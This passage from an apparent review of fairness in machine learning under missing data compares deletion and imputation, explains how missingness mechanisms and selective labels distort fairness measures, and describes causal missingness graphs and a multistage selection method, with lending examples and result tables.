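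Ulichney and Coston tested their estimator on US intensive care records, using simulated outcomes so that they knew the true error. They trained a model at one hospital and estimated its error at three others with different mixes of age and ethnicity. Their estimator had the least bias at all three. Methods that corrected only for the new population or only for the selectively observed outcomes were biased, as was a simple combination of both sets of weights. They estimated only the model's overall error, so a fairness audit would have to repeat the estimate for each group, with fewer patients each time.

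Their method assumes that outcomes are missing at random (MAR) given the recorded features, which the observed data cannot directly confirm. When they added an unobserved variable that affected both the outcome and its chance of being recorded, every estimator became more biased as the variable's influence grew. Their estimator performed about as well as any under mild and moderate violations of the assumption, but none performed well under large ones.

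Pfohl, Harris and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding challenges to the interpretation of disaggregated evaluations of algorithmic fairness*, identify which kinds of selection cause problems even for an ideal model, one that predicts each group's outcomes as well as the features allow. If selection into the data depends only on features or only on group, people in the full population with the same score have the same chance of the outcome, whatever their group. If selection depends on the outcome together with features or group, this is no longer guaranteed. They conclude that comparing groups in a selected sample may be invalid unless the analyst states how the selection worked.

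Pfohl and colleagues use weights to test whether differences in groups' features account for a difference in the model's performance. They reweight the whole population to match one group's features. An auditor who weights applicants by income in this way learns how much of a gap is associated with income, but these weights don't correct for deleting the applicants who left the race box blank.

An analyst who doubts the estimated selection probabilities can also plan for the worst case. Du and Wu assume that the true probabilities lie within some margin of the estimated ones, and train their model against the least favourable values in that range. *A Practical Upper Bound on Selection Bias Effects in Medical Prediction Models* (2026) takes a similar approach to evaluation. It estimates the worst performance a medical model could have in a population that its developers have not observed.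 The method uses data on age, sex and income, which are often recorded for the wider population too and probably influence who ends up in medical datasets.

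## Experiments comparing deletion with imputation

Developers also have to deal with incomplete rows before training a model. They can delete the rows or fill in the gaps, and the choice can change how the model treats different groups. Most experiments comparing the two methods remove values from ordinary features, such as age or capital gains, and keep race and sex complete, so they are only indirectly relevant to a lender whose applicants leave the race box blank. Some of their results still seem to contradict the case against deletion.

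### Gaps among complete and incomplete rows

Martínez-Plumed and colleagues carried out the first systematic study. When they checked four fairness toolkits in 2019, AI Fairness 360 and Fairness-Comparison dropped incomplete rows, Themis-ML dropped incomplete columns, and Aequitas left data cleaning to the user. Dropping rows excludes people with incomplete records from the fairness results, so the researchers examined whether those people differed from people with complete records.

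It used the three datasets for which the researchers had rejected MCAR, and compared how often each group had the favourable outcome. That meant earning over $50,000 in the Adult census data, not reoffending in the Florida data, and surviving on the Titanic. These are the gaps between groups, in percentage points:

| | Share of rows incomplete | Gap in complete rows | Gap in incomplete rows | Gap in all rows |
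|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, white people and others | 7.4% | 10.4 | 3.6 | 10.1 |
| Adult, men and women | 7.4% | 19.9 | 11.2 | 19.5 |
| Florida, white people and others | 4.4% | 9.2 | 7.2 | 8.6 |
| Florida, women and men | 4.4% | 11.9 | 2.4 | 11.6 |
| Titanic, first class and others | 20.3% | 31.2 | 27.2 | 31.5 |
| Titanic, women and men | 20.3% | 54.6 | 47.3 | 53.7 |

The gap was smaller among incomplete rows than among complete rows in all six comparisons. Martínez-Plumed and colleagues called the incomplete rows fairer and asked why everyone was deleting them.

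"Fairer" is a strong word here, because the table describes people's outcomes before any model made a decision. Bhatti and colleagues also point out that incomplete rows may contain a larger share of people with poor outcomes in both groups, which could shrink the gap by itself. Suppose 30% of men and 10% of women with complete rows earn over $50,000, a gap of 20 points. If people with incomplete rows are half as likely to earn that much, the rates are 15% and 5%, and the gap is 10 points, although men are still three times as likely as women to earn over $50,000. Lower earnings in incomplete rows are plausible for the Adult data, where most of these rows lack both occupation and type of employer, as they might for people without a job.

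Chance may also have contributed, because the Florida data has only 314 incomplete rows. If about 45% of the people in those rows reoffended, as in the full dataset, the standard error of a gap between two groups is at least 5.6 points. The difference between 2.4 and 11.9 is then less than two standard errors. The six comparisons also come from only three sets of incomplete rows, so they are weaker evidence than six separate datasets would be.

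Martínez-Plumed and colleagues then trained decision trees that can use incomplete rows directly. If a person's value for one feature is missing, the tree uses another feature that usually sorts people the same way. Over 100 random splits of each dataset, trees trained only on incomplete rows had the smallest gaps but were also the least accurate. In the Florida data they were right 55.5% of the time, compared with about 55% for a rule predicting that nobody will reoffend. That rule has no gap because it makes the same prediction for everyone, and a tree that has learned little will tend to have a small gap.

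Training on all rows instead of only the complete ones gave slightly higher accuracy and, in four of the six comparisons, a smaller gap between groups. Most of the differences were tiny. In the Adult data, the gap between men and women was 18.7 points with all rows and 18.9 with only the complete rows.

The last experiment compared deletion with very simple imputation, which replaced each missing value with the column's average or most common value, for six types of model. Imputation generally raised accuracy, and more accurate models tended to have larger fairness gaps. Random forests, which combine many decision trees, were an exception because imputation made them more accurate without widening the gap. In five of the six comparisons, for every model trained after deletion, there was a model trained after imputation that was at least as accurate and had no larger a gap. Martínez-Plumed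 and colleagues therefore favoured keeping the incomplete rows.

### Deletion before training

Bhatti and colleagues viewed deletion more favourably. They started with complete data, after discarding the 3,620 incomplete rows from Adult, and then created missing values at a rate of 50%. The missing values were in capital gains for Adult, checking account status and credit history for the German credit data, and age and risk category for the Florida data.

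They repeated this under MCAR, MAR and MNAR, and handled the missing values in four ways: deletion, filling in the most common value, predicting the value by regression, and copying it from the most similar people (*k*-nearest neighbours). They then trained four types of classifier and tested them on complete data.

Their significance tests cover 18 combinations of dataset, sensitive attribute and fairness measure. The type of classifier made a significant difference in 16 of them, the method of handling missing values in 13, and the missingness mechanism in 4. After allowing for interactions, they concluded that the mechanism had no significant effect of its own. Deletion most often gave the smallest average disparity, while filling in the most common value or copying values from similar people gave the largest. Random forests were the fairest classifiers on average and logistic regression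 the least fair. Fairer combinations were less accurate in the German data, but the other two datasets showed no clear trade-off.

This result partly reflects the weakness of crude imputation. When half the values in a column are missing, filling in the most common value makes many people look the same. In the Adult data, both this method and copying values from similar people tended to push disparities between men and women more than one standard deviation above those of models trained on complete data. Bhatti and colleagues did not test multiple imputation, which fills each gap several times to reflect uncertainty, because they knew of no established way to combine the resulting fairness measures.

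The version of missing at random (MAR) in these experiments also limited the harm from deletion. The chance of a missing value depended only on the sensitive attribute, so values were missing completely at random within each group. Deletion left a random sample of the disadvantaged group, so it did harm only by shrinking that group and changing the mix of groups.

Even MNAR can spare a model trained on complete rows. If the chance of a complete row depends on the features and the group but not on the outcome, Bayes' rule gives

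P(Y = 1 | X, A, R = 1) = P(Y = 1 | X, A) × P(R = 1 | X, A, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | X, A) = P(Y = 1 | X, A)

People with low incomes may not report them, but those who do still repay as often as others with the same income. A flexible enough model can learn the correct relationship between income and repayment from them, provided that enough of them answer. This no longer holds if people who will default are more likely to leave income blank than others with the same features. An experiment in which missingness depended on the outcome could easily have found that the missingness mechanism had a larger effect.

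Testing on complete data also made deletion look better than it would in practice, because the models never had to decide about someone with a missing value. A lender that trains only on complete applications will still receive incomplete ones, and it will have to impute the missing values, drop the affected features or pass the applications to a person.

Other experiments differ on whether the missingness mechanism matters. According to Bhatti and colleagues, Wang and Singh found that their reweighting method hardly changed fairness under MCAR and improved it most under MNAR, which suggests that the mechanism mattered. Wang and Singh did not specify exactly how they created the missing values, so it is hard to tell why the results differ. In a 2022 study that Bhatti and colleagues also describe, Caton and colleagues used only MCAR. They found that an imputation method's effect on fairness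 depended on the classifier. The share of missing values made no significant difference, but it ranged only from 1% to 10%.

### Imputation errors that differ between groups

An imputation method can be accurate on average and still be much worse for one group. Suppose recorded incomes average $60,000 in one group and $40,000 in another, and three quarters of them come from the richer group. The overall average is $55,000. If the missing incomes resemble the recorded ones, filling every gap with this figure understates the richer group's missing incomes by $5,000 on average and overstates the poorer group's by $15,000.

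*Fairness without Imputation* (2021), by Jeong, Wang and Calmon, identifies three ways that imputation can produce unfair models: unequal accuracy, using different imputation methods in training and testing, and choosing an imputation method without knowing what the model will predict. The paper proves that no single imputation method ensures fairness for every prediction task. It instead proposes a decision tree that needs no imputation, because training determines which branch people with a missing value follow at each split. However, fitting the tree requires solving an optimisation problem that can take a lot of computing.

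An obvious repair is to fill each gap with the average for the person's own group. Jeanselme, De-Arteaga and colleagues (2023), in *Imputation Strategies Under Clinical Presence*, show that this can backfire. If an analyst fills every gap in a group with the same value v, the average squared error is

(v − mean of the missing values)² + variance of the missing values

Only the first term depends on v, so the best choice of v is the mean of the missing values, which the analyst cannot see. If the gaps are random within each group, as in Bhatti and colleagues' version of MAR, the group's recorded average is a good estimate of that mean. But doctors often record a measurement because they expect it to be unusual. Suppose they mainly weigh patients who look underweight in one group. The recorded weights in that group average 55 kg, the unrecorded ones average 68 kg, and the recorded average for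 all patients is 70 kg. The group average is then off by 13 kg and the overall average by only 2 kg.

Jeanselme and colleagues prove that one cannot tell from the recorded data alone which average is better. They describe several reasons why medical records have different gaps for different groups. Poorer patients may have less access to tests. Doctors may also follow guidelines that recommend a test only for symptoms typical of the group researchers have studied most. For instance, men with heart failure more often report chest pain, while women may experience fatigue, which may not prompt further tests.

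The choice of average also affected predictions in their experiments, which included simulations and MIMIC III, a widely used set of hospital records. Methods with similar overall performance could affect a marginalised group differently, and sometimes changed which group the model served better. They advise trying several imputation methods and comparing the models' performance in each group, since nobody can check the filled-in values.

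### Missing values as information

A missing value can help predict the outcome. In surveys about drinking, for example, people with alcoholism are more likely to skip questions because of the stigma. Imputing typical answers for them makes their responses look like everyone else's.

Feng, Calmon and Wang (2023) prove in *Adapting Fairness Interventions to Missing Values* that imputing first can lower the best accuracy any classifier can reach under an equalized odds constraint. For any number *a* below one third, there is a population in which imputation lowers this accuracy by at least *a*, whichever imputation method the analyst uses and however much data there is.

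For example, suppose a question has only one possible answer, which 90% of applicants give, and all of them would repay. The other 10% leave it blank, and all of them would default. A model that uses the blanks as information is right every time. Imputation replaces the blanks with the only possible answer, so all applicants have the same data, and the most accurate model approves everyone and is right 90% of the time. Both models satisfy equalized odds, but imputation lowers accuracy by 10 percentage points.

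The theorem shows only that such populations exist. Feng and colleagues found that methods that kept track of which values were missing did about as well as ordinary imputation on the MCAR and MAR versions of the Adult and Florida data. Under MNAR, two of these methods did significantly better, especially on accuracy.

The simplest method sets each missing value to zero and adds a column that is 1 when the value is missing. A linear model then learns a weight w for the feature and a weight b for the added column. This is equivalent to replacing each missing value with b/w, so training in effect chooses the imputed value that is most useful for the prediction. More elaborate methods let the weights of other features change when a value is missing, or train separate models for people with different patterns of missing values. Neither was consistently better than the simplest method.

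Feng and colleagues also used a survey of over 23,000 American high school students with naturally occurring missing values. The education of a student's second caregiver was missing for 35.5% of white and Asian students and 51.0% of students from other racial groups. Recording which values were missing helped here too, although the size of the gain depended on the fairness method, and one combination became more accurate but less fair. The study was designed to avoid losing information from missing values, but it first used listwise deletion to drop every student whose race (the sensitive attribute) or maths score (the outcome) was missing, because its fairness methods needed both.

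Using blanks as evidence has risks. Feng and colleagues warn that people may hide a value if it would count against them more than a blank would. In lending, blanks are also likely to hurt the people who leave them. If members of one group leave more blanks because they fear discrimination, a model that penalises blanks will penalise that group. The column that records missing values then works partly as a proxy for the sensitive attribute.

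### Missing records stored as zeros

Sometimes a dataset does not show that values are missing. US government agencies often have records of mental health treatment for people on Medicaid, the public insurance programme for people with low incomes, but not for people with private insurance. A privately insured person who had treatment five times may appear in the data with a zero, just like someone who had none. Akpinar, Lipton and Chouldechova (2024), in *The Impact of Differential Feature Under-reporting on Algorithmic Fairness*, studied how these false zeros affect models that select the people at highest risk.

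False zeros make a feature look less important than it is. Let Z be the true number of treatments and m the share of people whose number is on record. With a single feature whose distribution is the same in both groups, and false zeros that occur at random, Akpinar and colleagues' regression equation reduces to

estimated effect = true effect × Var(Z) / (Var(Z) + (1 − m) × E(Z)²)

If the number of treatments has a mean of 2 and a variance of 2, and half the records are missing, the estimated effect is half the true effect. With several features, the model also shifts weight from the under-reported feature to others that are correlated with it.

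In theory, the group with more false zeros could be selected either more or less often. In the experiments with income data and the Florida data, it was selected less often. Akpinar and colleagues also used a county's birth records to predict which newborns child protective services would later remove from their families. When they set mental and behavioural health records to zero for mothers without Medicaid, the model selected families on Medicaid about 10% more often. Some of the effect carried over to Black families, who were more likely to be on Medicaid.

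The usual remedies did badly. Deleting every row with a zero gave the correct weights for prior convictions in the Florida data but made the disparity worse, because the false zeros were still there when the model made its predictions and the corrected model put more weight on them. Multiple imputation treated real zeros as missing and replaced many of them with positive numbers, which reversed the disparity. Dropping a feature could also create a disparity. Without hours worked, the income model selected too many women as high earners, because women in the data worked 35.4 hours a week on average and men 40.1.

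Akpinar and colleagues did better with methods designed for false zeros. They changed the training procedure to allow for under-reporting, and at prediction time they replaced each zero with the estimated average true value for people in the same group who also had a recorded zero. In the Florida data, this greatly reduced the disparity with no visible loss of accuracy. But the method requires the rate of false zeros in each group, and the procedure for estimating that rate assumes that false zeros occur at random within groups.

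Missing values in the sensitive attribute can also go unnoticed. If a lender's software stores an unanswered race question as "white" or "other", the file will look complete, and analysts won't know which records to delete or which values to impute.

### People left out because their group is small

Researchers also delete people whose group is on record. Simson, Fabris and Kern (2024), in *Lazy Data Practices Harm Fairness Research*, examined 142 papers and found 59 that used the Florida data and gave enough detail to show how they handled race. Of these, 38 dropped some racial groups, 20 merged groups, and one kept all six categories. Only two groups remained in 53 of the 59 papers. Only the paper that kept all six categories treated Asian or Native American defendants as separate groups.

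Merging small groups keeps their members in the data but can hide how a system treats them. If a lender approves 70% of one small group and 30% of another of equal size, the merged group's approval rate is 50%. The lender will appear to satisfy demographic parity if it also approves 50% of white applicants. Martínez-Plumed et al. and Bhatti et al. both compare white people with everyone else, so their results cannot show whether deletion or imputation harms a particular minority.

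These choices can also change which model looks fairest. Simson and colleagues found nine papers that used data from a Portuguese bank's telephone marketing, with seven different combinations of dataset version and group definition. They trained 13 models under each combination and ranked them. Rankings by predictive performance were similar across combinations, with an average correlation of 0.75. Rankings by equalized odds had an average correlation of only 0.04, so a model's fairness rank under one combination barely predicted its rank under another. Bhatti and colleagues' finding that random forests are fairest on average may therefore depend on how they defined their groups.

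Simson and colleagues found that ten of the 22 papers using the German credit data had extracted people's sex from a column that does not contain enough information to determine it. Bhatti and colleagues also use sex as a sensitive attribute in this dataset for three of their 18 combinations, so those three results deserve less weight.

### Why a fairer model can come with a wrong measurement

Bhatti and colleagues found that deleting incomplete rows from a model's training data often led to smaller disparities. However, deleting such rows from the test data can badly distort the measured disparity.

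Suppose the lender that approved 600 of 1,000 applicants from group a and 400 of 1,000 from group b deletes its incomplete applications and trains a new model on the rest. If the new model approves 575 applicants from group a and 425 from group b, the gap in approval rates falls from 20 points to 15, so the new model is fairer by demographic parity.

If the lender measures the gap using only applicants who gave their group, it keeps 40% of group b's refused applicants and 80% of everyone else, as in case (ii). For the old system, this gave a gap of 2.9 points. For the new one, the lender counts 460 approvals among 800 applicants from group a (57.5%) and 340 among 570 from group b (59.6%), a gap of 2.1 points in favour of group b. The true gap is 15 points in favour of group a. Deleting records before training helped, but deleting them before measurement gave the wrong gap for both systems.

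*Auditing the Imputation Effect on Fairness of Predictive Analytics in Higher Education* (2021) found that imputation made predictions about students more accurate but widened the demographic parity gap for Black and Hispanic students with every model tested. The choice of imputation method made little difference. It also found that the average gap grew as imputation brought more minority students into the data. The gap may have widened because imputation made the models less fair, or because deletion had removed students whom the models already treated worse. Testing the models trained with deletion and those trained with imputation on the same students, including those with incomplete records, would help to separate these explanations.

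Martínez-Plumed and colleagues recommend testing every model on all rows, regardless of how the developer trained it. If an applicant's income is missing, a lender can impute it, run the model, and record the decision under the applicant's known race. If the applicant's race is missing, the lender can still run the model but does not know which group's approval rate should include the decision.

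## How the reason for missingness decides which criteria can be checked

An auditor who drops every applicant whose race is not recorded can get some fairness measures right and others wrong. The reason race is missing determines which measures are right.

The formula for a measured approval rate also works within a narrower set of people. For example, the true-positive rate is the approval rate among people who would repay. After deletion, it becomes

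P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1, R = 1) = P(Ŷ = 1 | A = a, Y = 1) × P(R = 1 | Ŷ = 1, A = a, Y = 1) / P(R = 1 | A = a, Y = 1)

The last fraction is 1 if creditworthy members of the group are equally likely to give their race whether the lender approved or refused them. In that case the measured rate is right. The same reasoning gives a condition for each criterion:

| Criterion | Condition | What it means within each group |
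|---|---|---|
| Demographic parity | R is independent of Ŷ given A | Approved and refused applicants are equally likely to be on record |
| Equalized odds | R is independent of Ŷ given A and Y | The same is true among people who would repay, and among people who would default |
| Predictive parity | R is independent of Y given A and Ŷ | Among people with the same decision, those who would repay and those who would default are equally likely to be on record |

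Equal opportunity needs the second condition only for people who would repay, and predictive parity needs the third only for approved applicants. These are all cases of a general rule that Mohan and Pearl give. Complete rows correctly show how one variable depends on others if, among people with the same values of those others, the variable is independent of whether the row is complete.

### The same group under different patterns of disclosure

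The second imaginary lender approved 400 of the 1,000 applicants in group b. Suppose 500 of the applicants were qualified, meaning they would repay, and the lender approved 350 of them, along with 50 of the 500 unqualified applicants. Here are the true rates and the rates after deletion under three patterns of disclosure. Precision, also called positive predictive value, is the share of approved applicants who would repay.

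| | True value | 80% of qualified and 40% of unqualified answer | 80% of approved and 40% of refused answer | 60% of approved, 90% of refused qualified and 50% of refused unqualified answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 40% | 50% | 57.1% | 40% |
| True-positive rate | 70% | 70% | 82.4% | 60.9% |
| False-positive rate | 10% | 10% | 18.2% | 11.8% |
| Precision | 87.5% | 93.3% | 87.5% | 87.5% |

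In the first pattern, the lender has records for 400 qualified people, of whom it approved 280, and 200 unqualified people, of whom it approved 20. Deletion removed the same share of approved and refused people at each level of qualification, so both error rates are still correct. But qualified people now make up two thirds of the group instead of half, which raises precision and brings the approval rate up to 50%. If the lender measures group a's approval rate correctly at 60%, the gap between the groups appears to be 10 points instead of 20.

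When disclosure depends on the decision, only precision is correct. A correct approval rate does not guarantee correct error rates. In the third pattern, the approval rate is correct because approved and refused applicants answer at the same rate, 60%. But the refused applicants who answer are more often qualified than those who don't, so the true-positive rate is 9 points too low.

The true-positive rate, false-positive rate and precision calculated for a group are all correct only if its approved qualified, refused qualified, approved unqualified and refused unqualified members disclose at the same rate. An auditor who wants to check both equalized odds and predictive parity therefore needs disclosure to be unrelated to both the outcome and the decision within each group.

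Repayment data include only approved applicants, so every group's measured true-positive rate is 100%. *Long-term Fairness with Selective Labels* proves that the measured equal-opportunity gap in such data is always zero, whatever the real gap is.

Error rates that the missing data leave unchanged can also help in training a model. In *Recovering from Biased Data*, Blum and Stangl (2019) consider training data that has lost some of a disadvantaged group's positive examples, such as people who would repay a loan. In one of their examples, the best possible model selects half of the group, and two thirds of the people it selects are positive. Then two thirds of the group's positive examples disappear at random. Only 40% of the remaining people the model would select are positive, so a learner that only minimises errors will reject the entire group.

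The best model keeps its true error rates on the damaged data, so it still satisfies equal opportunity there. Blum and Stangl prove that requiring equal opportunity during training recovers the best model, if the labels are not too noisy and the other group is large enough. Requiring demographic parity could make the learner choose a different model, because the best model now selects 50% of the undamaged group but only 41.7% of what remains of the damaged one. The proof assumes that both groups have the same true share of positives, which is often untrue or unknown.

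### Causal graphs with missing data

It is hard to judge directly whether R is independent of Ŷ given A and Y, but easier to say what causes what, for instance that the lender's staff ask approved borrowers for their race again at closing. Mohan and Pearl's missingness graphs can be used to derive conclusions about independence from such causal claims.

In these graphs, each variable is a point, and an arrow runs from each direct cause to its effect. Every variable with missing values also has its own R, which *Causal Inference in medicine and in health policy, a summary* (2021) compares to a switch. The file shows the variable's true value when the switch is on and a blank when it is off. Arrows run to the switch from whatever affects the chance of a blank.

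Mohan and Pearl illustrate this with a school survey that records pupils' age, gender and obesity, but some pupils don't give their weight. If some pupils lose their questionnaires by accident, no arrow enters the switch for obesity, and the data are missing completely at random (MCAR). If rebellious teenagers refuse to answer, an arrow runs from age to the switch, and the data are missing at random (MAR). If obese pupils refuse out of embarrassment, an arrow runs from obesity to its own switch, and the data are missing not at random (MNAR). In this last case, no method can recover the joint distribution of the three variables from the survey and the graph alone, however many pupils take part.

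A rule called d-separation shows which variables are independent. To find out whether two variables are independent among people who share the same values of some others, an analyst traces every path between the two, ignoring the direction of the arrows. The arrows matter at each point along the way:

- **Chain:** income → decision → disclosure. Richer applicants get more approvals, and approved applicants answer more often. Comparing only people with the same decision blocks this path.
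- **Fork:** decision ← income → disclosure. Income affects both, which makes approved applicants more likely to answer. Comparing only people with the same income blocks this path.
- **Collider:** skill → test score ← coaching. Skill and coaching can be unrelated among all candidates. But among candidates with the same score, the coached ones tend to be less skilled, so comparing people with the same score opens this path.

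If every path is blocked, the two variables are independent.

Suppose that only race and the decision affect whether the lender's applicants disclose their race. Every path from repayment to disclosure then passes through one of those two, so comparing people of the same race with the same decision blocks them all. Precision can therefore still be checked after deleting applicants whose race is missing. But if richer applicants are also more willing to answer, income links disclosure to both the decision and repayment. Comparing people by race, decision and repayment leaves those paths open, so deletion can bias any of the criteria. Inverse-probability weights that include income can help because comparing people with the same income blocks the paths through income.

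Deletion can also open a path, because it keeps only people whose switch is on, and the switch is a collider whenever two things affect it. In *When Listwise Deletion Works*, Lin and Liu (2026) test how this affects regressions that estimate a treatment's effect. They simulated 20,000 people and removed one background variable for 25% of them in three ways, all MNAR. When the chance of a gap depended only on the variable's own value, regression on the complete rows gave the right effect. When it also depended on an unrecorded cause of the outcome, ordinary regression gave the wrong effect, but weighting people by their chance of receiving the treatment corrected it. When the influence of that unrecorded cause also depended on the treatment, none of the methods they tried on the incomplete data gave the right effect.

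Knowing that data are MNAR is therefore not enough to tell whether deleting incomplete rows works. Lin and Liu also show that the same causes of missingness can count as MAR or MNAR depending on which column has the gaps, without changing whether deletion is valid. This applies to fairness measures too. If the chance that a row is complete depends only on race, deletion leaves every group's error rates, precision and approval rate correct, whichever column has the gaps.

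### When past decisions remove whole rows

Goel and colleagues use missingness graphs for datasets that include only people who got a favourable decision in the past (D = 1). Such a dataset contains these people's features, sensitive attributes and outcomes, but nothing about people who got an unfavourable decision (D = 0). A developer then trains or tests a new model, with decisions Ŷ, on this dataset.

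The old decision D and the new model's prediction Ŷ both depend on the applicant's features X, which creates a fork, Ŷ ← X → D. Comparing people with the same race and outcome does not block it. Goel and colleagues conclude that error rates calculated from the file do not approach the true ones, however much data it contains. The same is true of approval rates.

For example, suppose the lender tests a new model on the 400 people in group b whom it approved. The new model would approve 330 of the 350 who were qualified and 40 of the 50 who were not, so its apparent true-positive rate is 94.3% and its apparent false-positive rate is 80%. Among the 600 people missing from the file, it would approve 50 of the 150 who were qualified and 30 of the 450 who were not, so its real rates across all 1,000 people are 76% and 14%.

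These errors can differ between groups. *Residual Unfairness in Fair Machine Learning from Prejudiced Data* (Kallus and Zhou, 2018) studies models adjusted to satisfy equal opportunity on such a file. Suppose a model has a true-positive rate of 90% for both groups in the file, but 80% for one group and 65% for the other among all applicants. The developer would not see this 15-point gap.

Kallus and Zhou prove that, under certain conditions, the remaining gap hurts the same group that past decisions treated more harshly. If a lender approved only the strongest applicants from one group, that group's members in the lender's data have unusually high scores. A cutoff based on those scores will be too high for the rest of the group. The same thing happened with New York police data on stops and searches. Goel and colleagues report that a model that supposedly satisfied equal opportunity wrongly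 targeted up to 20% of innocent white Hispanic people and 14–15% of innocent Black people, compared with 11% of innocent white non-Hispanic people.

### What a developer can still learn from the file

Some fairness algorithms use other quantities. One is P(Y | X, A), the chance of repayment for people with given features and race. Another is P(X, A), which describes how common each combination of features and race is among all applicants. Goel and colleagues worked out whether a developer can recover these from the file, depending on who made the old decisions:

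| Who made the old decisions | Role of information that is not in the file | P(Y given X, A) | P(X, A) |
|---|---|---|---|
| An automated system | None | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person, with or without advice from an algorithm | Affects the outcome only through recorded features | Recoverable | Not recoverable |
| A person, with or without advice from an algorithm | Affects the outcome directly | Not recoverable | Not recoverable |

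P(X, A) is never recoverable in these graphs because the features affected the old decisions. For example, a lender cannot tell from the incomes of approved applicants how many poorer people applied. Changing the estimation method will not help, but the lender can avoid the problem by keeping the applications it refuses or by finding outside data on the population.

The chance of repayment is easier to recover when an automated system made the decisions. Among applicants with the same features and race, approval is then unrelated to whether they would repay, so approved applicants repay at the same rate as refused applicants would have.

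The developer may need to include race in this calculation. Suppose borrowers of one race face discrimination at work that makes repayment harder, even when their recorded features match other borrowers'. If the old system also used race, approved applicants with given features are not a representative sample of all applicants with those features, and a simple estimate of P(Y | X) is wrong. Goel and colleagues leave open whether another method could recover P(Y | X).

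Recovery also requires at least some approved applicants of every kind, a requirement Mohan and Pearl include in their definition of recoverability. If an automated system refused everyone with a credit score below 600, the file contains no repayment data on them, and a developer has to extrapolate from people with higher scores. Approving a few randomly chosen applicants below the cutoff would provide the missing evidence but would lead to some extra defaults.

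Decisions by people are harder because a person may notice something that the file does not record. Goel and colleagues give the example of a judge who can see whether a defendant's family has come to court, which may also be related to reoffending. In lending, suppose half of the applicants with a given income and credit history have relatives who would help them in a crisis. Of these, 80% would repay, compared with 40% of the others, so the true repayment rate is 60%. If a loan officer senses the difference and approves 90% of those with such relatives and 30% of the others, 70% of the approved applicants will repay. The developer will then overestimate how safe it is to lend to applicants with this income and credit history.

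Unrecorded information is harmless if it affects the outcome only through recorded features. For example, an applicant's rich parents might influence a loan officer's decision but affect repayment only by adding to the applicant's savings, which the file records. The same condition applies whether or not an algorithm advises the officer.

The direction of the arrows in the causal graph also matters. In lending, Goel and colleagues assume that features such as income cause the outcome. In hiring, the outcome of interest may be skill, which causes a feature such as a test score. Suppose expensive schools coach their pupils for the test, and recruiters favour those schools regardless of score. Among candidates with the same score, those who were coached are less skilled on average and more likely to be hired. An estimate of skill at that score based on the employer's records of hired candidates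 would therefore be too low. If the arrow between skill and test score were reversed and the rest of the graph stayed the same, the estimate would be correct.

### How much fairness guarantees degrade

Goel and colleagues tested several fairness methods on the Adult income data and the Florida reoffending data. They trained a simple model, deleted every training record that it scored below a cutoff, and trained the fairness methods on the rest. They left the test data complete. The gaps between groups, in percentage points and ignoring which group they favoured, were as follows:

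| Method and measure | Adult, training data | Adult, test data | Florida, training data | Florida, test data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Calibrated equalized odds, false-positive rate | 0.7 | 7.3 | 0.2 | 6.1 |
| Calibrated equalized odds, false-negative rate | 0.3 | 3.8 | 0.6 | 9.9 |
| Reject option, rate of favourable decisions | 3.9 | 11.4 | 2.3 | 26.5 |

The calibrated method adjusts a trained model's predictions to reduce differences in error rates between groups. The reject option changes decisions about people near the cutoff to bring the groups' rates of favourable decisions together. Both seemed to come close to their targets on the incomplete training data, but the gaps between groups were about 3 to 40 times as large on the complete test data.

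Missing rows may be only part of the explanation, because models often do better on their training data than on new data, even when nothing is missing. Goel and colleagues made a cleaner comparison using another method, which reweights people before training. They trained it with and without the deleted records and tested both versions on complete data. Deletion increased the gap in favourable decisions from 7.1 to 24.1 points in the Adult data and from 11.9 to 23.4 in the Florida data. The gap in true-positive rates grew from 2.9 to 13.3 points in Adult and from 1.1 to 22.7 in Florida.

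By contrast, one method, which aimed to equalise the share of wrong favourable decisions, was slightly fairer on the complete Adult test data than on the training data, scoring 0.68 against 0.63 on a scale where 1 is best. All these figures are single values without margins of error, and the deletion was severe because it removed everyone below the cutoff. Still, the increase that deletion caused in the reweighting test is large on both datasets.

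### Building an algorithm from recoverable quantities

Goel and colleagues conclude from their results that a fairness algorithm should use only quantities its developer can recover from the available data. They apply this principle to selection in stages, such as when a recruitment agency screens applicants before an employer interviews some of them.

The agency sees features X₁, which include the sensitive attribute. The employer also sees X₂, such as interview results, but learns Y, success in the job, only for people it hires. An earlier method, from *The Price of Local Fairness in Multistage Selection* (Emelianov et al., 2019), finds the best selection rules for all stages together. But it needs a central planner who controls every stage, and it needs the joint distribution of X₁ and X₂ among all applicants, which cannot be recovered.

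Goel and colleagues' alternative, called DF², needs only each applicant's chance of success given the features seen so far. For the employer, this is P(Y | X₁, X₂), which it can estimate from the people it hired if its past decisions used only those features. The agency needs P(Y | X₁), which it can calculate as

P(Y | X₁) = Σ P(Y | X₁, X₂) × P(X₂ | X₁)

where the sum runs over the possible values of X₂. For example, suppose 40% of candidates with a certain test score interview well and 60% interview badly, and their chances of success are 80% and 30%. The overall chance for that score is 0.4 × 0.8 + 0.6 × 0.3 = 50%. If the employer hired 90% of those who interviewed well and 20% of the others, the success rate among its hires with that score would be 67.5%. The calculation needs interview results for everyone who passed the first stage, so the employer must keep records of people it interviewed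 and turned down.

At each stage, let rⱼ be the chance that applicant j would succeed, and dⱼ the probability with which the algorithm selects that applicant. DF² chooses the values of d to maximise

Σ dⱼ × rⱼ

while selecting a fixed number of people and satisfying a fairness constraint. With the number of places fixed, this also maximises precision. For demographic parity, the average d must be the same in both groups. For equal opportunity, this ratio must be the same:

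Σ dⱼ × rⱼ / Σ rⱼ

An applicant with a 70% chance of success counts as 0.7 of a successful person, so the ratio estimates what share of the group's potentially successful people the algorithm selects. The sums cover only current applicants, who are all on file, so calculating them doesn't require knowing how common these applicants' features were among past applicants.

When each decision is made separately, the first stage may reject someone whom the second would have chosen. Goel and colleagues prove a limit on this risk, assuming that people with a higher final score are never less likely to pass the first stage. The share of deserving candidates lost is then at most the first-stage failure rate among people exactly at the final cutoff. If 5% of those borderline candidates would fail the first stage, DF² loses at most 5% of the people who should get a place. The risk is small when the two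 stages' scores agree and the first stage is much less selective than the second.

In tests on the Adult, Florida and German credit data, the first stage let through between 30% and 100% of applicants, and the second always selected 30% of the original applicants. DF² matched the precision of the centralised method under both demographic parity and equal opportunity. Goel and colleagues found almost the same precision with three stages, and a slight drop for the German data.

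DF² also makes every stage fair, which Emelianov and colleagues call local fairness. An algorithm that only has to make the final selection fair has more freedom, because it can favour one group at an early stage and compensate later. But DF² was only marginally less precise than a centralised method with that freedom. Local fairness suits separate organisations better, since each can answer for its own decisions.

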